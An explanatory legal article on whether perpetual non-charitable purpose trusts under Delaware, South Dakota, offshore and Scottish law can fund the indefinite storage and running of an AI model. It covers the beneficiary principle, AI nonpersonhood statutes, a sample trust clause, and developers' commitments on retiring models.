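# Perpetual non-charitable purpose trusts for maintaining software and digital property

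## Why trust law wants a beneficiary, and how purpose trusts do without one

A non-charitable purpose trust holds money for a purpose instead of a person, and the courts do not count that purpose as charity. Most people who set one up want to provide for a pet. Delaware, South Dakota and several offshore jurisdictions let such a trust run without a time limit, which makes it the natural candidate for anyone who wants to pay indefinitely to store and run an AI model or other software.

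Suppose a woman has talked to the same AI model every day for ten years. She owns a copy of its weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) and a computer that runs them. Her will leaves $2 million to a trust company, which must spend it on keeping that model running, and everything else to her nephew. Five years after she dies, the company unplugs the computer, tells nobody and keeps collecting its fee. Who can take the company to court?

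In an ordinary trust, the settlor, here the woman, creates and funds the trust. The trustee, here the company, owns the trust property but must use it as the trust terms require. The beneficiary is the person for whose good the trustee holds the property. The beneficiary can sue to enforce the trust, but the settlor normally cannot, even while alive. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons, 2018), an article on how the novelist might have used a trust to control her letters, lists three things that a trust needs: an intention to create it, some property, and beneficiaries whom a court can identify. A court will appoint a trustee if the will does not name one, but it will not supply a beneficiary.

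Simmons traces this insistence on someone who can sue to the origin of the trust. Until 1540 English landowners could not leave land by will, so they began conveying it to someone who promised to hold it for another person's benefit. The common-law courts treated the recipient simply as the owner, bound only by honour to keep the promise. The obligation became a trust when someone could enforce it, once the courts of equity began ordering such owners to perform in order to protect the person the promise was meant to help.

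Under current law, an AI model cannot itself be the beneficiary, because it is property and property cannot own property. The nearest precedent is a California case about a gift to a dog. Thelma Russell's will left everything to her friend Chester Quinn and to Roxy Russell, an Airedale terrier. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California held the dog's half void, and a niece took it. Simmons gives two reasons why a gift to an animal fails: a chattel cannot accept a gift, and it cannot hold title. An animal also cannot sue a trustee, which is why Simmons puts a trust for a puppy closer to a trust for a toaster than to one for an infant. An AI model could draft a complaint, but it has no standing to file one. Some American states have also passed "nonpersonhood statutes", and Liebman (2026) discusses their bearing on artificial intelligence, along with animal rights and ecology.

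### The beneficiary principle in three cases

The rule that stands in the woman's way is called the beneficiary principle. It requires a private trust to have identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce it in court. Lawyers usually trace it to the High Court of Chancery's decision in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode had left the residue of her personal estate to the bishop, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved. Her next of kin sued. The bishop wanted nothing for himself, so the family would take the money unless this was a valid charitable trust. Counsel for the family pointed out that "liberality" had once covered combats between wild beasts and gladiators and might now cover an exhibition of pictures, which made the instruction too vague for any court to carry out.

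Sir William Grant, the Master of the Rolls, agreed. He reasoned that a power of disposition that no court could control "would be ownership, and not a trust", and so "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance" (quoted in Morris, 2020, *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*). Lord Eldon upheld the decision on appeal in 1805, and the family got the money. He added that a court must be able to review how the trustee runs the trust and correct any maladministration.

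Grant's reasoning requires both that a court can tell whether the trustee is doing the job and that somebody is entitled to bring the trustee before it. Cracherode's gift was too vague to meet the first requirement. The woman's instruction can be specific enough to meet it, since an auditor can check whether a particular model is running on a particular machine, but nobody is entitled to bring her trustee to court.

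*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) treated the two demands as separate grounds. The settlement was connected with the *Observer* newspaper, and its trustees were to apply the fund to purposes such as "the maintenance of good relations between nations" and the independence of newspapers. According to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trusts void because the purposes were uncertain and because nobody could enforce them. He went a little further than Grant on enforcement. *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025) stresses his demand for somebody who could enforce "a correlative equitable right" to the property, which in orthodox doctrine means a beneficiary. The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952) described the case as a friendly action, which the parties brought in the principal founder's lifetime to settle any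 doubts, and the defect as easy to put right.

The most famous trust to fail for lack of a beneficiary is George Bernard Shaw's. Shaw died in 1950 and left the residue of a large estate to promote a new phonetic alphabet with at least forty letters. His trustee was to estimate how many people wrote English with the existing twenty-six and how much time each of them would save by switching. The will called this purpose charitable. In *Re Shaw* (1957) the court decided that it was not, despite the argument that a more sensible alphabet would educate and benefit the public. The trust failed because, as a private trust, it had no beneficiaries. Time's *Education* column reported that Shaw had named a fallback in case the courts rejected the trust. The Public Trustee later arranged, on a small budget, for a new alphabet and a book of one of Shaw's plays printed in it.

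Of these cases, Shaw's should most worry a software owner. Simmons cites commentators who attribute the failure partly to doubt about whether anyone could accomplish the purpose with certainty. Still, an alphabet is a concrete and harmless purpose compared with Cracherode's benevolence or Astor's international goodwill. Shaw also had the money to pay for it, but nobody had a right to make the trustee carry it out.

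### Two old ways round the rule

Charitable trusts have never had to satisfy the beneficiary principle. A trust to relieve hunger has no particular hungry person who can insist on payment, so the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, though Simmons notes that attorneys general are often criticised for policing charities weakly. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, Grant assumed that a charitable bequest does not fail for having a general object, since the King or the court will decide how to apply it. Charitable trusts can also last forever and receive tax relief.

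The woman's trust would have difficulty qualifying as charitable. The recognised charitable purposes are the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, government, and other things that benefit the community. In *Willett v Willett* (1923), a Kentucky court upheld a gift of $1,000 for a dog named Dick under a state statute that validated "humane" gifts. The court also accepted that a fountain for thirsty animals would be charitable and that a gift for the donor's own horses would not. A trust to keep one person's model running for its own sake seems much closer to the gift for the horses.

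A trust to maintain a historic model that scholars could use might have a better chance of qualifying as charitable, because it would serve education. But a judge may ask whether the trust benefits the public. Theodore Schroeder, a retired lawyer, left about $36,000 to publish his own writings, many of which attacked the Mormon faith. In 1956 a Connecticut court read one of the pamphlets, called it "a truly nauseating experience" and held the trust invalid. The money went to first cousins in whom Schroeder had taken no interest.

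The other way around the rule is the honorary trust, which English lawyers call a trust of imperfect obligation. The trustee may carry out the purpose, and a court will not stop them, but nobody can compel them to do it. Simmons quotes the property scholar John Chipman Gray, who made much the same point about funerals in 1902. No one can compel an executor to follow the burial directions in a will, but if the executor follows them, the courts will protect the executor from the heirs.

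The standard cases are graves, masses for the dead and pets. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842) an owner left £50 a year for the upkeep of a favourite black mare, and the court upheld the gift because the person entitled to the leftover money could come to court if the trustee misapplied it. Morris relays the objection that this person ends up richer if nobody looks after the mare. The nephew would be in the same position. He might well sue a trust company that stole the money, but he would have no reason to sue one that left the computer off and saved the electricity.

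In *Re Endacott* (1959), the Court of Appeal declined to extend these decisions, which Lord Justice Harman called "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant". The accepted list covered graves and monuments, masses, particular animals, more doubtfully clubs and similar associations, and a few oddities such as the promotion of fox-hunting. It did not include looking after an object. In 1901 an English court had struck down a trust to keep a portrait in repair, which is about the closest the old cases come to a stored program. A trustee in England also cannot rescue a failed purpose trust by treating it as a mere permission to spend, because the Court of Appeal has held that "a valid power cannot be spelt out of an invalid trust".

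A later decision, *Re Denley's Trust Deed*, made a small exception. A High Court judge upheld a trust of land for a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees, because the purpose directly or indirectly benefited identifiable people who could go to court to enforce it. A will might copy this by naming friends who may use the model. Morris thinks the decision is wrong in principle, though it remains good law. A more obvious drawback for the woman's aim is that such a trust depends on there being friends who still want to use the model.

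### The modern American rule

Most American states now rely on a statute rather than the trustee's honour. The Uniform Trust Code, a model act, is in force in thirty-six states, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Section 408 of the code validates a trust for the care of an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime, and the trust ends when the animal dies. Section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes, including maintaining software.

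Pennsylvania has enacted section 409 with small changes. The Pennsylvania Statutes, under *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, allow a trust for a valid non-charitable purpose with no beneficiary. The trust can name someone to enforce it, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint someone. The trustee may spend the property only on its intended use, except for any part that a court finds is more than that use requires. The statute also sets a time limit: "The trust may not be enforced for more than 21 years."

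So the woman's gift is valid under section 409, though it would not be in England. If a company unplugs the computer in year five, someone can hold it to account, but no one can in year twenty-two, because the trust is enforceable for only 21 years. That period comes from an old common-law limit on how long purpose trusts may last, and it is long enough for most cats and dogs. *Purpose Trusts*, a guide for will-writers in England, where honorary trusts for animals have the same limit, warns that it is too short for a tortoise. Section 408 lets a trust for an animal last for the animal's life, but it does not cover software, which has no natural lifespan.

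The Delaware, South Dakota and offshore statutes go further and remove the time limit. Bermuda legislated in 1989 and the Cayman Islands in 1997. Smith (2018) traces how such offshore ideas moved into the law of larger countries in *Give the People What They Want?*. Scotland passed its own scheme in 2024. Brown and Iwobi would like England to do the same, but the reform project there has stalled.

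### What the rule was for

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, published in June, argues that the beneficiary principle was an enforcement device. On this account, courts required a beneficiary so that someone with a legal claim would monitor the trustee, not because they had a unified theory of how trusts serve human flourishing. Crawford sees the spread of purpose trusts as a systematic response to the limits of that rule. Trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions are the limiting case, which Crawford thinks current law "most likely" already permits but would restrict.

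The old cases support much of this. Grant required "somebody" in whose favour the court could act, so that the trustee could be controlled. Charities could do without beneficiaries because the attorney general could sue. The court allowed even the £50 for the black mare because it had found a person who might complain. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026), another paper by Crawford, adds that settlors increasingly use "silent" trusts, which limit what the beneficiaries know. A trust can therefore have a valid beneficiary and still have nobody monitoring the trustee.

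Honorary trusts fit less well, because courts let trustees maintain graves and horses even though no one could compel them to. The small sums involved may be part of the reason, as Simmons suggests about trusts for masses, where heirs had little to gain from a challenge. A deeper disagreement is about what kind of right Roxburgh meant in *Astor*. Morris, following the trust scholar Paul Matthews, holds that the trustee's duty and the beneficiary's right are inseparable, so an outsider who can enforce the trust but has no interest in the property turns it into something like a contract. If that is correct, naming an enforcer does not answer the old objection, and purpose trusts are valid only where a statute makes them so. Delaware has such a statute but England does not, which is a reason to expect the woman's gift to fail in England even if her will names someone to police the company.

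Crawford's description of AI companions as the limiting case seems right, at least if trust law wants a beneficiary so that someone can enforce the trust. People may hear a neglected dog, and a pet trust ends when the pet dies. A trust company could replace the woman's model with a cheaper one that talks in much the same way, and no death would bring the accounts to a close. Detecting the replacement would depend on the person she had appointed to check, and later on that person's successors.

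## Stating what is to be kept and run

Whoever monitors the trust company can detect a substituted model only if the woman's will describes the original. The instruction "Keep my model running" does not describe it, and a trustee could claim to follow that instruction by storing the weights in a vault, starting the model once a year, leaving a machine on day and night, or subscribing to whatever the developer now sells under the same name. These options differ in price and in what can go wrong, and a trustee who switches to each new version is not preserving the old one.

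### Four purposes

Storing the weights is the least demanding of a trustee's duties. The trustee keeps several copies in different places, moves them to new drives before the old ones fail, and checks that nothing has changed. The trustee can check this exactly by using a program to compute the file's hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly be different if even one number in the file has changed, and comparing it with the hash in the will. But even if the file passes this check every year for a century, there may be no way to open it by then.

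Keeping the model able to run means preserving everything the weights depend on, and the only convincing test is to start the model and ask it something. In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another expected that to cost nearly as much as running them full-time. The reply was that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly session would need very little compute unless the old software proved difficult to install. These are informal guesses, but the worry about old software seems right, and the problem grows with each year the model isn't run.

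The woman probably wants the model to run continuously, but that is hard to define. A language model computes only when it receives text, so between messages it sits idle in a machine's memory unless another program keeps prompting it. "Continuous running" could therefore require a machine that is always ready to answer, or one that generates text around the clock for no reader. A sensible trustee would choose the first reading because it is cheaper. If she wants the second, she has to say so. She should also say how much downtime she will tolerate, because machines need repairs.

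Updating could mean installing new drivers and security patches, which changes the software around the model, or further training, which changes the model's weights and therefore the model itself. The woman might want further training, since a companion that learns nothing after her death will gradually become outdated. Any further training, though, produces a file that no longer matches the hash. The trustee can solve this by keeping the original untouched and training a copy, but the trustee then has two models to maintain, and the will must specify which one gets the money if there isn't enough for both.

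Keeping the model able to run looks like the best main purpose for most settlors. Storage alone may preserve something useless, running the model continuously means paying for a lot of idle hardware, and a general power to update it gives the trustee a discretion that an outsider could hardly police.

### What has to survive besides the weights

The weights can't be used without inference code that carries out the right arithmetic on them in the right order. The trustee also needs the tokenizer that the developers used in training, which splits the user's text into pieces and gives each piece a number. With a different tokenizer, the number that stood for "dog" might stand for "seven", and the model would produce gibberish. Finally, the trustee needs the settings that control how the model picks its words and the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

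The things to be kept also include whatever makes the model hers, such as its system prompt and memory files. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, can fix a companion's name and manner. Memory files are notes on earlier conversations that the software feeds into later ones. If anybody can download the woman's model, these files may matter more than the weights, because thousands of people may hold the same weights but the ten years of notes about her exist only on her machine.

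Hardware is the part most certain to fail. Inference code usually relies on a particular family of chips and drivers that the manufacturer will one day stop supporting. The trustee can stock spare machines, though these deteriorate even when unused. It can also pay someone to rewrite the code for newer chips, or use an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. Emulation leaves the old code unchanged but slows it down, and the trustee may not find a ready-made emulator for a specialised AI chip.

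The woman could take a cheaper precaution by adding a plain version of the model's inference code to the archive, along with written instructions for an engineer who has never seen a machine like hers. A language model's arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, which any ordinary processor can do slowly, and programmers have written such code for some open models in under a thousand lines.

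### What the trustee should own

The trustee will find all of this easier if it owns what it has to maintain. Simmons calls this arrangement a res purpose trust, "res" being the legal term for trust property. If a trust pays for the care of a dog that belongs to somebody else, the trustee may struggle to inspect the dog or remove it from a neglectful owner. Simmons makes the same point about a trust to prune an oak on a neighbour's land, which works only while the neighbour cooperates. A trustee that owns the computer and the files doesn't need anyone's permission to switch the model on.

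Ownership by a trustee also avoids the need to bind later buyers. Simmons imagines the owner of a restored 1963 Thunderbird who wants to stop all later owners from fitting chrome wheels or antilock brakes. A court would probably refuse to enforce that ban against a buyer, but if a trustee keeps the car, the settlor can rely on the trustee's duty to preserve it. A flat order never to sell would usually fail too, so Simmons leaves the trustee free to sell and relies on the practical deterrent that the trustee would find it much harder to maintain the property after selling it.

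That deterrent works less well for software because the woman's trustee, unlike a farmer's trustee selling the farm, could sell a copy of her model, including its memory files, and keep the original. Her will should therefore deal with copies separately.

Simmons also sees a risk that a court might read the Uniform Trust Code's provision on surplus property as ruling out a res purpose trust whose property earns no income. A bill that South Dakota's legislature took up in 2018 expressly allows the trust to own the thing it serves.

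The woman's trustee could own the computer, the drives, a copy of the weights, any code she paid for, and whatever rights she has in her own prompts and notes. It could hold a domain name for as long as it renewed the registration, and it could take over contracts for electricity, hosting and repairs if the suppliers agree. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, provides that a person does not become a beneficiary merely by receiving payments that further the purpose, unless the trust's terms say otherwise. Under that default rule, an engineer paid to repair the machine does not gain a beneficiary's rights.

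The weights need more care, because owning a drive does not by itself give the owner the right to use the files on it. Apache 2.0, which many developers of open-weight models use, is a perpetual and irrevocable licence by its terms. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models is non-transferable, and Meta can end it for a breach, after which the user must delete the model. With a licence like Meta's, the trustee should accept the terms in its own name while the developer still offers them, rather than assume that it inherits the woman's permission.

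### What developers promise about retired models

Suppose instead that the woman never had the weights and talked to a commercial model through its developer's website. Her trustee could then own little more than an account, which gives access to a service that the developer can change or withdraw.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, undertook to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. It made the same promise for models that it puts to significant internal use from then on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that much remained to be done to preserve access.

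The woman cares about access, but Anthropic has promised only to store the weights. It called preserving them a small, low-cost first step. It still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number. The developer thus treats storing a model and running it as separate undertakings.

Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded with a page of advice on moving to another model.

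Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that many users and researchers found the model unusually compelling, but that the company is not committing to keep every retired model available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, acknowledges that users who value a specific model must migrate when it retires. The company hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

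A trust can do little with a developer's hope, and even the firm commitment on weights is a public announcement that a user's trustee probably could not enforce. The enforcer of the woman's trust could sue the trustee, but the trustee has no obvious claim against the developer. If she wants to preserve a hosted model, the realistic purpose is to pay for access while the developer offers it and to reserve some money to obtain and run a copy if the weights ever become available.

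### A sample clause

If she does have the weights, she can demand far more. The following clause adapts one Simmons drafted for a farmer who wants her land kept intact.

> 1. My trustee shall preserve the Model and, so long as practical and feasible, keep it able to run. "The Model" means the weights file with the hash in Schedule A. I value this particular model, and conversation of the same quality from another would not replace it.
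>
> 2. My trustee shall hold three copies of the Model and of the other files in Schedule A, as they stood at my death, in at least two places, and shall check every copy against its hash each year.
>
> 3. Every three months my trustee shall start the Model, run the tests in Schedule B and send the results to the enforcer.
>
> 4. My trustee shall let the people in Schedule C talk to the Model when they ask to.
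>
> 5. My trustee may repair or replace code and hardware. It may run a version with different weights only if the original cannot run at reasonable cost and that version passes the tests in Schedule B. It shall never discard the original.
>
> 6. If money runs short, my trustee shall put paragraph 2 first, then paragraph 3, then paragraph 4.
>
> 7. I ask my trustee, but do not oblige it, to keep the Model and to release no copies of my memory files. The Model owns nothing and is not a beneficiary.

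The last sentence of paragraph 1 states the settlor's motives. Simmons suggests that this may help to protect the trust if somebody later asks a court to alter its terms. A judge who knows that the settlor valued this model in particular has a reason to refuse a cheaper substitute.

Keeping a copy that matches a specified hash is a much more certain purpose than the "benevolence and liberality" in Ann Cracherode's will, because a court can check whether the hash matches. "Practical and feasible" and "reasonable cost" are looser, but courts regularly apply such standards. Schedule B is the weak point because a court cannot measure whether "the version still sounds like her model".

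An engineer can measure for the court how far a new version of a language model diverges from the original. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (tokens are the pieces into which the tokenizer cuts text). If *p* is the original's probability for a token and *q* is the new version's, the engineer adds up *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the possible tokens, then averages the result over many points. The average is zero if the two versions agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. A test over 10,000 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs a billion of the original's probabilities, or about two gigabytes at two bytes each.

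Somebody has to record those numbers while the original still works, and somebody has to set the pass mark. The woman could help set it while she is alive by talking to several altered versions and saying which she would accept.

Attainability is easier to show. Delaware requires a purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", and people store and run models every day. An order to run the model forever without interruption could be challenged on the ground that no machine can comply, so paragraph 1 requires only what is practical.

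The purpose must also be lawful. *Purpose Trusts in Michigan* (2024), a note by the trust company Greenleaf Trust, gives a typical rule, which also requires the purpose to be consistent with public policy and possible to achieve. Running software under a valid licence should meet these requirements, at least when the trust begins.

South Dakota's statute fits the clause especially well. Its text, reproduced in AnimalLaw.info's *Trust for care of animal, care of other property*, validates trusts for the "care, maintenance, promotion, continuation, conservation, upkeep" or preservation of any property. It separately validates trusts for any other lawful non-charitable purpose, so it should matter little whether a file of weights counts as property.

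### Five hard cases

Suppose the trust company wants to save money by compressing the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version can run on a much cheaper machine, but its weights are different numbers. Under paragraph 5, the company may run the smaller version only if the original has become unreasonably expensive and the smaller version passes the tests. The company must still keep the full-sized file. Lossless compression, such as zipping the file, is not a problem because it allows the original to be restored exactly.

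A port to new chips does not change the weights, and the clause allows it. The answers may still change slightly, because computers round off as they add and different chips add in different orders. A tiny difference early in a reply can change one word and then a whole sentence. A test that required identical replies would therefore fail a good port. The comparison of probabilities tolerates rounding and should still catch a serious programming error.

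Somebody might train a successor on the woman's conversations until it talks just as the old model did. Her friends might even like it more. Paragraph 5 would allow it only as a last resort, and only if it passed.

A will that allows regular retraining should also require the trustee to compare every new version with the original reference numbers. If the trustee compares each version only with the one before, small changes that each look harmless could add up to a completely different model without any version failing a test.

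The vendor's replacement model is an easier case, because under this clause it is not the Model, whatever it is called. A settlor who would accept a replacement should say so expressly. That may be a reasonable thing to want, but she would then be paying for a subscription to the vendor's current model, not preserving the original.

Once the last person in Schedule C has died, paragraph 4 no longer applies, but the company still checks hashes and asks the model test questions every three months, with only the enforcer to see the results. The trust can continue without users because neither Delaware's statute nor South Dakota's requires a purpose trust to have one.

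Whether the trust should continue depends on why she made it. If she wanted company for her friends, the will should end the trust when the last of them dies, or name them as beneficiaries alongside the purpose, which Simmons calls a hybrid purpose trust. If she thought the model worth preserving for its own sake, the trust need not end when no one is left to talk to the model.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

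The clause ends by stating that the Model owns nothing and is not a beneficiary, in response to recent American legislation against legal status for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted such bills in twelve states since 2022 and laws in four (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee). Neither Delaware nor South Dakota is among the four. Do any of these measures apply to a trust that only maintains an AI model?

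The Idaho Legislature acted first with *House Bill 720* (2022), which prohibits granting personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. The resulting section, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), is in a chapter on who may be a party to a lawsuit. It would prevent the woman's model from suing her trustee, though the model could not do so even without the section.

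Idaho's personhood statute does not stop a trustee from maintaining an inanimate object, and another Idaho statute, headed *Purpose Trusts*, allows a trust for any purpose and requires no beneficiary. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, defended the personhood bill as protecting the right to own and control technology, which a trustee exercises by owning a model.

The laws in North Dakota and Tennessee are definitions. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes artificial intelligence from the state code's definition of "person". Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the original bill would have prohibited grants of personhood, and that legislators cut it back to a definition. In the code as Counsel Stack publishes it, "person" includes an organization and "organization" includes a trust. The woman's trust would therefore be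 a person in North Dakota and the model inside it would not, which is the arrangement she needs.

Tennessee's legislators narrowed their bill in much the same way, according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025). FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the measure became law in April 2026 and that its definition of "person" excludes algorithms, software, computer hardware and every type of machine.

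Utah's law is broader. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids a governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and the Code defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person. If a will left money "for the benefit of my AI companion", a relative contesting the gift could argue that a court enforcing it would be recognising a right in the companion.

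The treatment of pets suggests that he would lose. Utah denies personhood to animals in the same list, yet the Utah Code's *Honorary trusts* (1998) validates trusts for them, and Liebman notes that the personhood laws do not purport to repeal such provisions. Liebman goes further and treats the pet as a beneficiary with a form of ownership. The pet statutes do not cover software trusts, so it is safer to give the model no interest at all. The practical obstacle in Utah is the 21-year limit on trusts for other non-charitable purposes.

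Some of the bills that have not become law are more detailed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would ban an AI system from holding title to any property (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Related House bills there died at the end of the session, according to UnGovr. In the newest proposal, a Kentucky legislator wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). A trust in which the company owns everything does not conflict with any of these bills.

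The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closest to causing trouble. It would bar AI systems from owning property, which is harmless here, but it would also attribute all assets "associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. The woman's $2 million is associated with an AI system in the ordinary sense. If the trust company runs the model itself, the bill would attribute the money to the company, which already holds it as trustee. If it hires a contractor to run the model, the contractor or even the original developer might claim to be the person responsible.

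A court would probably reject that claim, because the provision seems aimed at people who hide assets behind a machine. Still, a trust with a server in Ohio should state in its hosting contract that the contractor acquires no interest in the fund.

The same bill would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under Ohio law. That could defeat a will that describes its purpose as keeping a conscious companion alive, because an Ohio court would have to treat the purpose as impossible. The sample clause avoids this problem by mentioning only files, tests and machines. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page.

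## Choosing the governing law

Settlors choose the law that governs a trust by naming it in the trust document, and they usually hire a trustee in that jurisdiction. Keeping a server in Ohio does not by itself make a trust an Ohio trust. The chosen law determines whether the purpose is valid, what the trust may own and who may act as trustee.

If the trust document neither names nor implies a governing law, a court has to determine it. Under the States of Jersey's *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984*, the judge looks for the place most closely connected with the trust when it began. That depends on where the settlor wanted the trust run, where the trustee does business, where the assets are and where the trustee must carry out the trust's purposes. This could take a long time to decide for a model with copies on three continents, so the will should name the law explicitly.

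Jersey's law does not validate a trust made by will if the trust is invalid where the testator was domiciled (roughly, where she had her permanent home). The Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* has the same exception. A settlor in England who wants an offshore trust should therefore create and fund it while she is alive.

### What counts as a valid purpose

Delaware has the shortest test, which requires a declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". House Bill 103 kept that phrase when it rewrote much of section 3556 in 2025. The purpose need not be reasonable or useful, so a judge who thinks it absurd to keep a chatbot running for nobody would need another ground to strike down the trust.

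South Dakota's list of valid purposes already fits the sample clause, and the state also has rules for how judges read the document. The South Dakota Legislature's *Trusts for noncharitable purposes*, section 55-1-20 of the state's code, requires judges to interpret it generously in favour of validity, presume that the settlor meant to impose a duty rather than express a wish, and admit outside evidence of her intentions if they need it. In the woman's case, that evidence could include letters to her lawyer or ten years of conversations with the model. It would help most where the will is vague about why she wanted the model kept.

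The Cayman Islands' version is called a STAR trust, after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law of 1997. Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025) cites a 2021 revision of the governing statute. A STAR trust can have any number or kind of purposes, as long as they are lawful and consistent with public policy. The settlor must create the trust in writing and declare that the STAR rules apply. Otherwise, it is an ordinary trust.

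Cayman law allows an unusual degree of vagueness. The trust document can give the trustee or anyone else the power to resolve an uncertainty, and if nobody does so, the court can rewrite the trust or settle a plan for running it. The court may declare a trust void for uncertain objects only if it cannot find the settlor's general intent from the evidence. Ann Cracherode's trust for "benevolence and liberality" might have been valid there. Under the same rule, the woman could name an engineer to decide whether an altered version is still her model if her tests don't settle it.

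Jersey defines a purpose as "any purpose whatsoever", whether or not anybody benefits, and expressly includes holding and managing property. A court may still declare the trust invalid if it is immoral, contrary to public policy or too uncertain to perform. The law firm Ogier advises settlors to be cautious because no Jersey case has established how certain a purpose must be. A Guernsey purpose trust needs the same legal certainties as any other trust, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to non-charitable purpose trusts in Guernsey* (2017). Bermuda's Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989 requires the purpose to be lawful, consistent with public policy and certain enough for a trustee to carry out.

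The Isle of Man is stricter. Under its Purpose Trusts Act 1996, the purpose must be certain, reasonable and possible, and must not be unlawful, immoral or contrary to public policy, according to Mondaq's *Guide To Trusts In The Isle Of Man*. The British Virgin Islands also requires a reasonable purpose. Its purpose-trust rules date back to amendments made in 1993, according to Trident Trust's *BVI Trustee Ordinance*.

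The nephew's lawyer would look for the word "reasonable" in the statute. It is lawful and possible to spend $2 million running a model after its last user has died, but a judge could still call it unreasonable when anyone can download the model. Theodore Schroeder's trust failed in Connecticut after a judge took a strong dislike to his pamphlets. A settlor with an odd purpose should prefer a statute that gives judges less discretion to apply their own taste.

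Scotland is the main onshore contrast outside the United States. Under the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024*, a private purpose trust exists where a trustee holds property for a specific purpose that is neither charitable nor otherwise public. According to Brown and Iwobi, the Scottish Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, thought that any trust must also confer an "identifiable benefit". They also cite Alexandra Braun, a critic of the scheme, who objects that this idea of benefit is unclear.

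The objection matters for software because the benefit may not stay easy to identify. It is clear while the woman's friends are talking to the model, but after they have gone, the trustee would have to argue that preserving the model is a benefit in itself, and a Scottish court might not agree. A settlor should also check that the Scottish ministers have made regulations bringing the Act's trust provisions into force.

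### What the trust may own

South Dakota's section 55-1-20 expressly permits a res purpose trust, so the woman's trustee could own both the computer and the files there.

Delaware's section 3556 has no such sentence. It requires the trustee to apply the property only to its intended use, and it lacks the Uniform Trust Code's exception for surplus property, which worried Simmons. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a note by a Delaware law firm, lists popular uses of these trusts, such as maintaining a collection of cars, guns or manuscripts, keeping a piece of land in perpetuity, and maintaining a cryogenically preserved person or animal. Such a trust could presumably maintain a computer and its drives as well.

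Whether it can own the files themselves is less clear. Greenleaf Trust (2026) reports that Delaware's Banking Modernization Act, signed in July 2026, recognises digital assets as personal property and authorises trust companies to hold them as fiduciaries. That may help, but "digital assets" often refers to cryptocurrency and may not cover a file of weights. A settlor can avoid the question by transferring the physical drives to the trustee, together with any copyright or licence she has in their contents.

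Restrictions on land matter only if the trust would own or lease the building where the machine runs. A STAR trust may not hold any interest in land in the Cayman Islands, though it may own a company that holds land there for the company's business. Jersey's law invalidates a trust so far as it applies directly to land in Jersey. According to Betley's *New Guernsey Trust Law*, Guernsey has no such ban if the trust is in writing.

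The Cayman and Jersey bans cover only local land, so a trust governed by either law can still keep its machines in Iceland or Ohio. Even in the Cayman Islands, a contract for space in a third party's data centre probably gives the trustee a right to a service rather than an interest in land, though a lease of the whole room would give the trustee an interest in land.

### Who may be the trustee

Cayman law is strictest about trustees. Unless a court authorises an exception, the trustee of a STAR trust must be, or include, a trust corporation, which in practice means a licensed trust company. At that company's Cayman office, the trustee must keep a record of the trust's terms, everyone who has put property into it, what it owns at the end of each accounting year and every payment it makes. Anyone who knowingly administers the trust without a trust corporation risks five years in prison. A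 trustee risks the same sentence for accepting property without taking steps to ensure that the settlor understands who can enforce the trust.

These rules would have made it harder for the company to unplug the woman's computer without telling anyone, but they also cost money. The government's charges are small. A trust with no local beneficiaries can register as an "exempted trust" for 500 dollars and pay the same each year. The licensed company's fees will be much larger, and the settlor also has to pay lawyers in two countries.

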